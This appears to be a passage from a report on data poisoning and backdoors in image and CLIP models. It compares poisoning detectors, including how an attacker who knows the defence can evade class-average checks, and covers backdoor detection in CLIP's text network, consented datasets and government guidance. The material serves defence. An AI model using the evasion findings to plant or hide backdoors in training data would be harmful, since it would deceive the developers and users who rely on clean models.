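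One of the methods was Confident Learning, which Northcutt and colleagues had used to find mistakes in standard test sets. On an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, it scored slightly higher at detection than a simple comparison with the average image of each class (95.9% against 95.1%). But after each method had removed the same number of images, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the simpler comparison. The detection score covers the whole ranking, most of which is easy, while each method removes only the images it ranks as most suspicious. These results are fairly direct evidence that a good tool for finding accidental mistakes can be a poor one for stopping an attacker.

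The choice of network mattered even more. Checking whether an image's label agreed with its neighbours' labels scored 96.7% when the neighbours came from a public network that had never seen the flipped labels, but only 54.6%, close to guessing, when they came from a model trained on those labels. A model that has learned wrong labels makes them look right, so the check fails to find them. Huang and colleagues' detector can still use a model trained on the poisoned data because it searches for strange clusters, and a model that has learned a trigger groups the pictures that contain it.

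The ranking of the two checks reverses when the attacker knows the defence. Against an attacker who chose labels to evade it, the comparison with class averages found 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the cruder check of neighbours found 58.5%. Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10 and four pairs of classes, so the reversal matters more than the exact percentages.

People who download a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check the model itself in *Assimilation Matters*. They search for an artificial "word" that makes CLIP's text network give nearly the same output whatever else the sentence contains. On 3,600 models with and without backdoors, the method reached an F1 score of 89.9%, a measure that penalises both missed backdoors and false alarms. It also found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's original CLIP, although nobody is thought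 to have planted any there, and it needed an extra step to tell these features from real backdoors. The backdoors in this test had textual triggers, and the attackers controlled the training procedure, so the results are only indirect evidence about poisoned photos.

### Licensed and consented collections

Controlled collection avoids some of these problems by limiting who can contribute. A company that licenses a stock-photo archive knows which business supplied each picture and has a contract with that business. The largest companies can afford such licenses. Freepik, a stock-image company, told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its archive of 200 million pictures to two large technology companies for two to four cents each. At that price, licensing as many pictures as LAION-5B lists would cost between $117 million and $234 million, if that many were available.

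A licence to use a picture doesn't guarantee what the picture shows, and stock archives also take uploads from the public. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly generator, which Adobe had advertised as a commercially safe alternative to models trained on scraped images, were AI-generated. Contributors had submitted them to Adobe's stock library. An attacker could submit altered photos in the same way, though the archive could trace them to an account.

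Consent from the people in the pictures is harder to get. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to the use of their pictures, were paid and can withdraw. FHIBE is about a thousandth the size of MS-Celeb-1M, and Sony intends it for testing models for bias, not for training them. It is good evidence that careful collection is possible, but its small size may explain why hardly anyone trains a large model on data collected this way. Because participants can withdraw, the dataset can shrink, so researchers need to record which version they used.

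YouTube collects consent on a larger scale. Since December 2024, creators have been able to let all or selected outside companies train on their videos. The setting is off by default. It records permission but doesn't check the videos, so it gives no protection against someone who alters a video and then opts in. It could even help an attacker by shrinking the pool of videos. If only one creator in a hundred opted in and a company used nothing else, 38 altered clips would make up a hundred times larger share of the pool than if every creator had opted in.

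Provenance records are useful for every kind of collection. At a minimum, a company can store the address, download date, licence and hash of each file, along with any changes it made. If someone later discovers that a domain served poisoned pictures, the company can find every file from that domain and every model trained on them. Content Credentials, an industry standard, go further by attaching a signed history to the file. But many websites strip this history from uploads, and a valid signature proves only who signed the file, so a signed picture can still contain a trigger.

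### What governments recommend and require

Official guidance mostly follows the research on link datasets. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published the information sheet *AI Data Security*, which discusses split-view poisoning and badly timed copies of sites like Wikipedia by name. It advises dataset compilers to publish hashes and downloaders to check them, and it warns users not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean. It also recommends using reliable sources and digital signatures, and keeping records of where data came from.

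The US standards institute NIST gives similar advice in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), updated in March 2025. That report classifies attacks and defences, and lists checking downloads against published hashes as a basic protection against hijacked domains. Both documents are voluntary for private companies. No reliable detector exists for pictures that were already poisoned at collection, so neither document can recommend one.

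The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary, companies name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

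An outsider could learn from such a summary that a company used LAION-5B or scraped a particular video site. The summary wouldn't list individual pictures or videos, so a creator still couldn't confirm that a model was trained on her work. It would also omit most of the small domains that an attacker could buy cheaply, since a site with a few hundred pictures is unlikely to be among the top 10%. The rule generally doesn't cover specialised systems, such as those that only recognise faces, because they are not general-purpose models.
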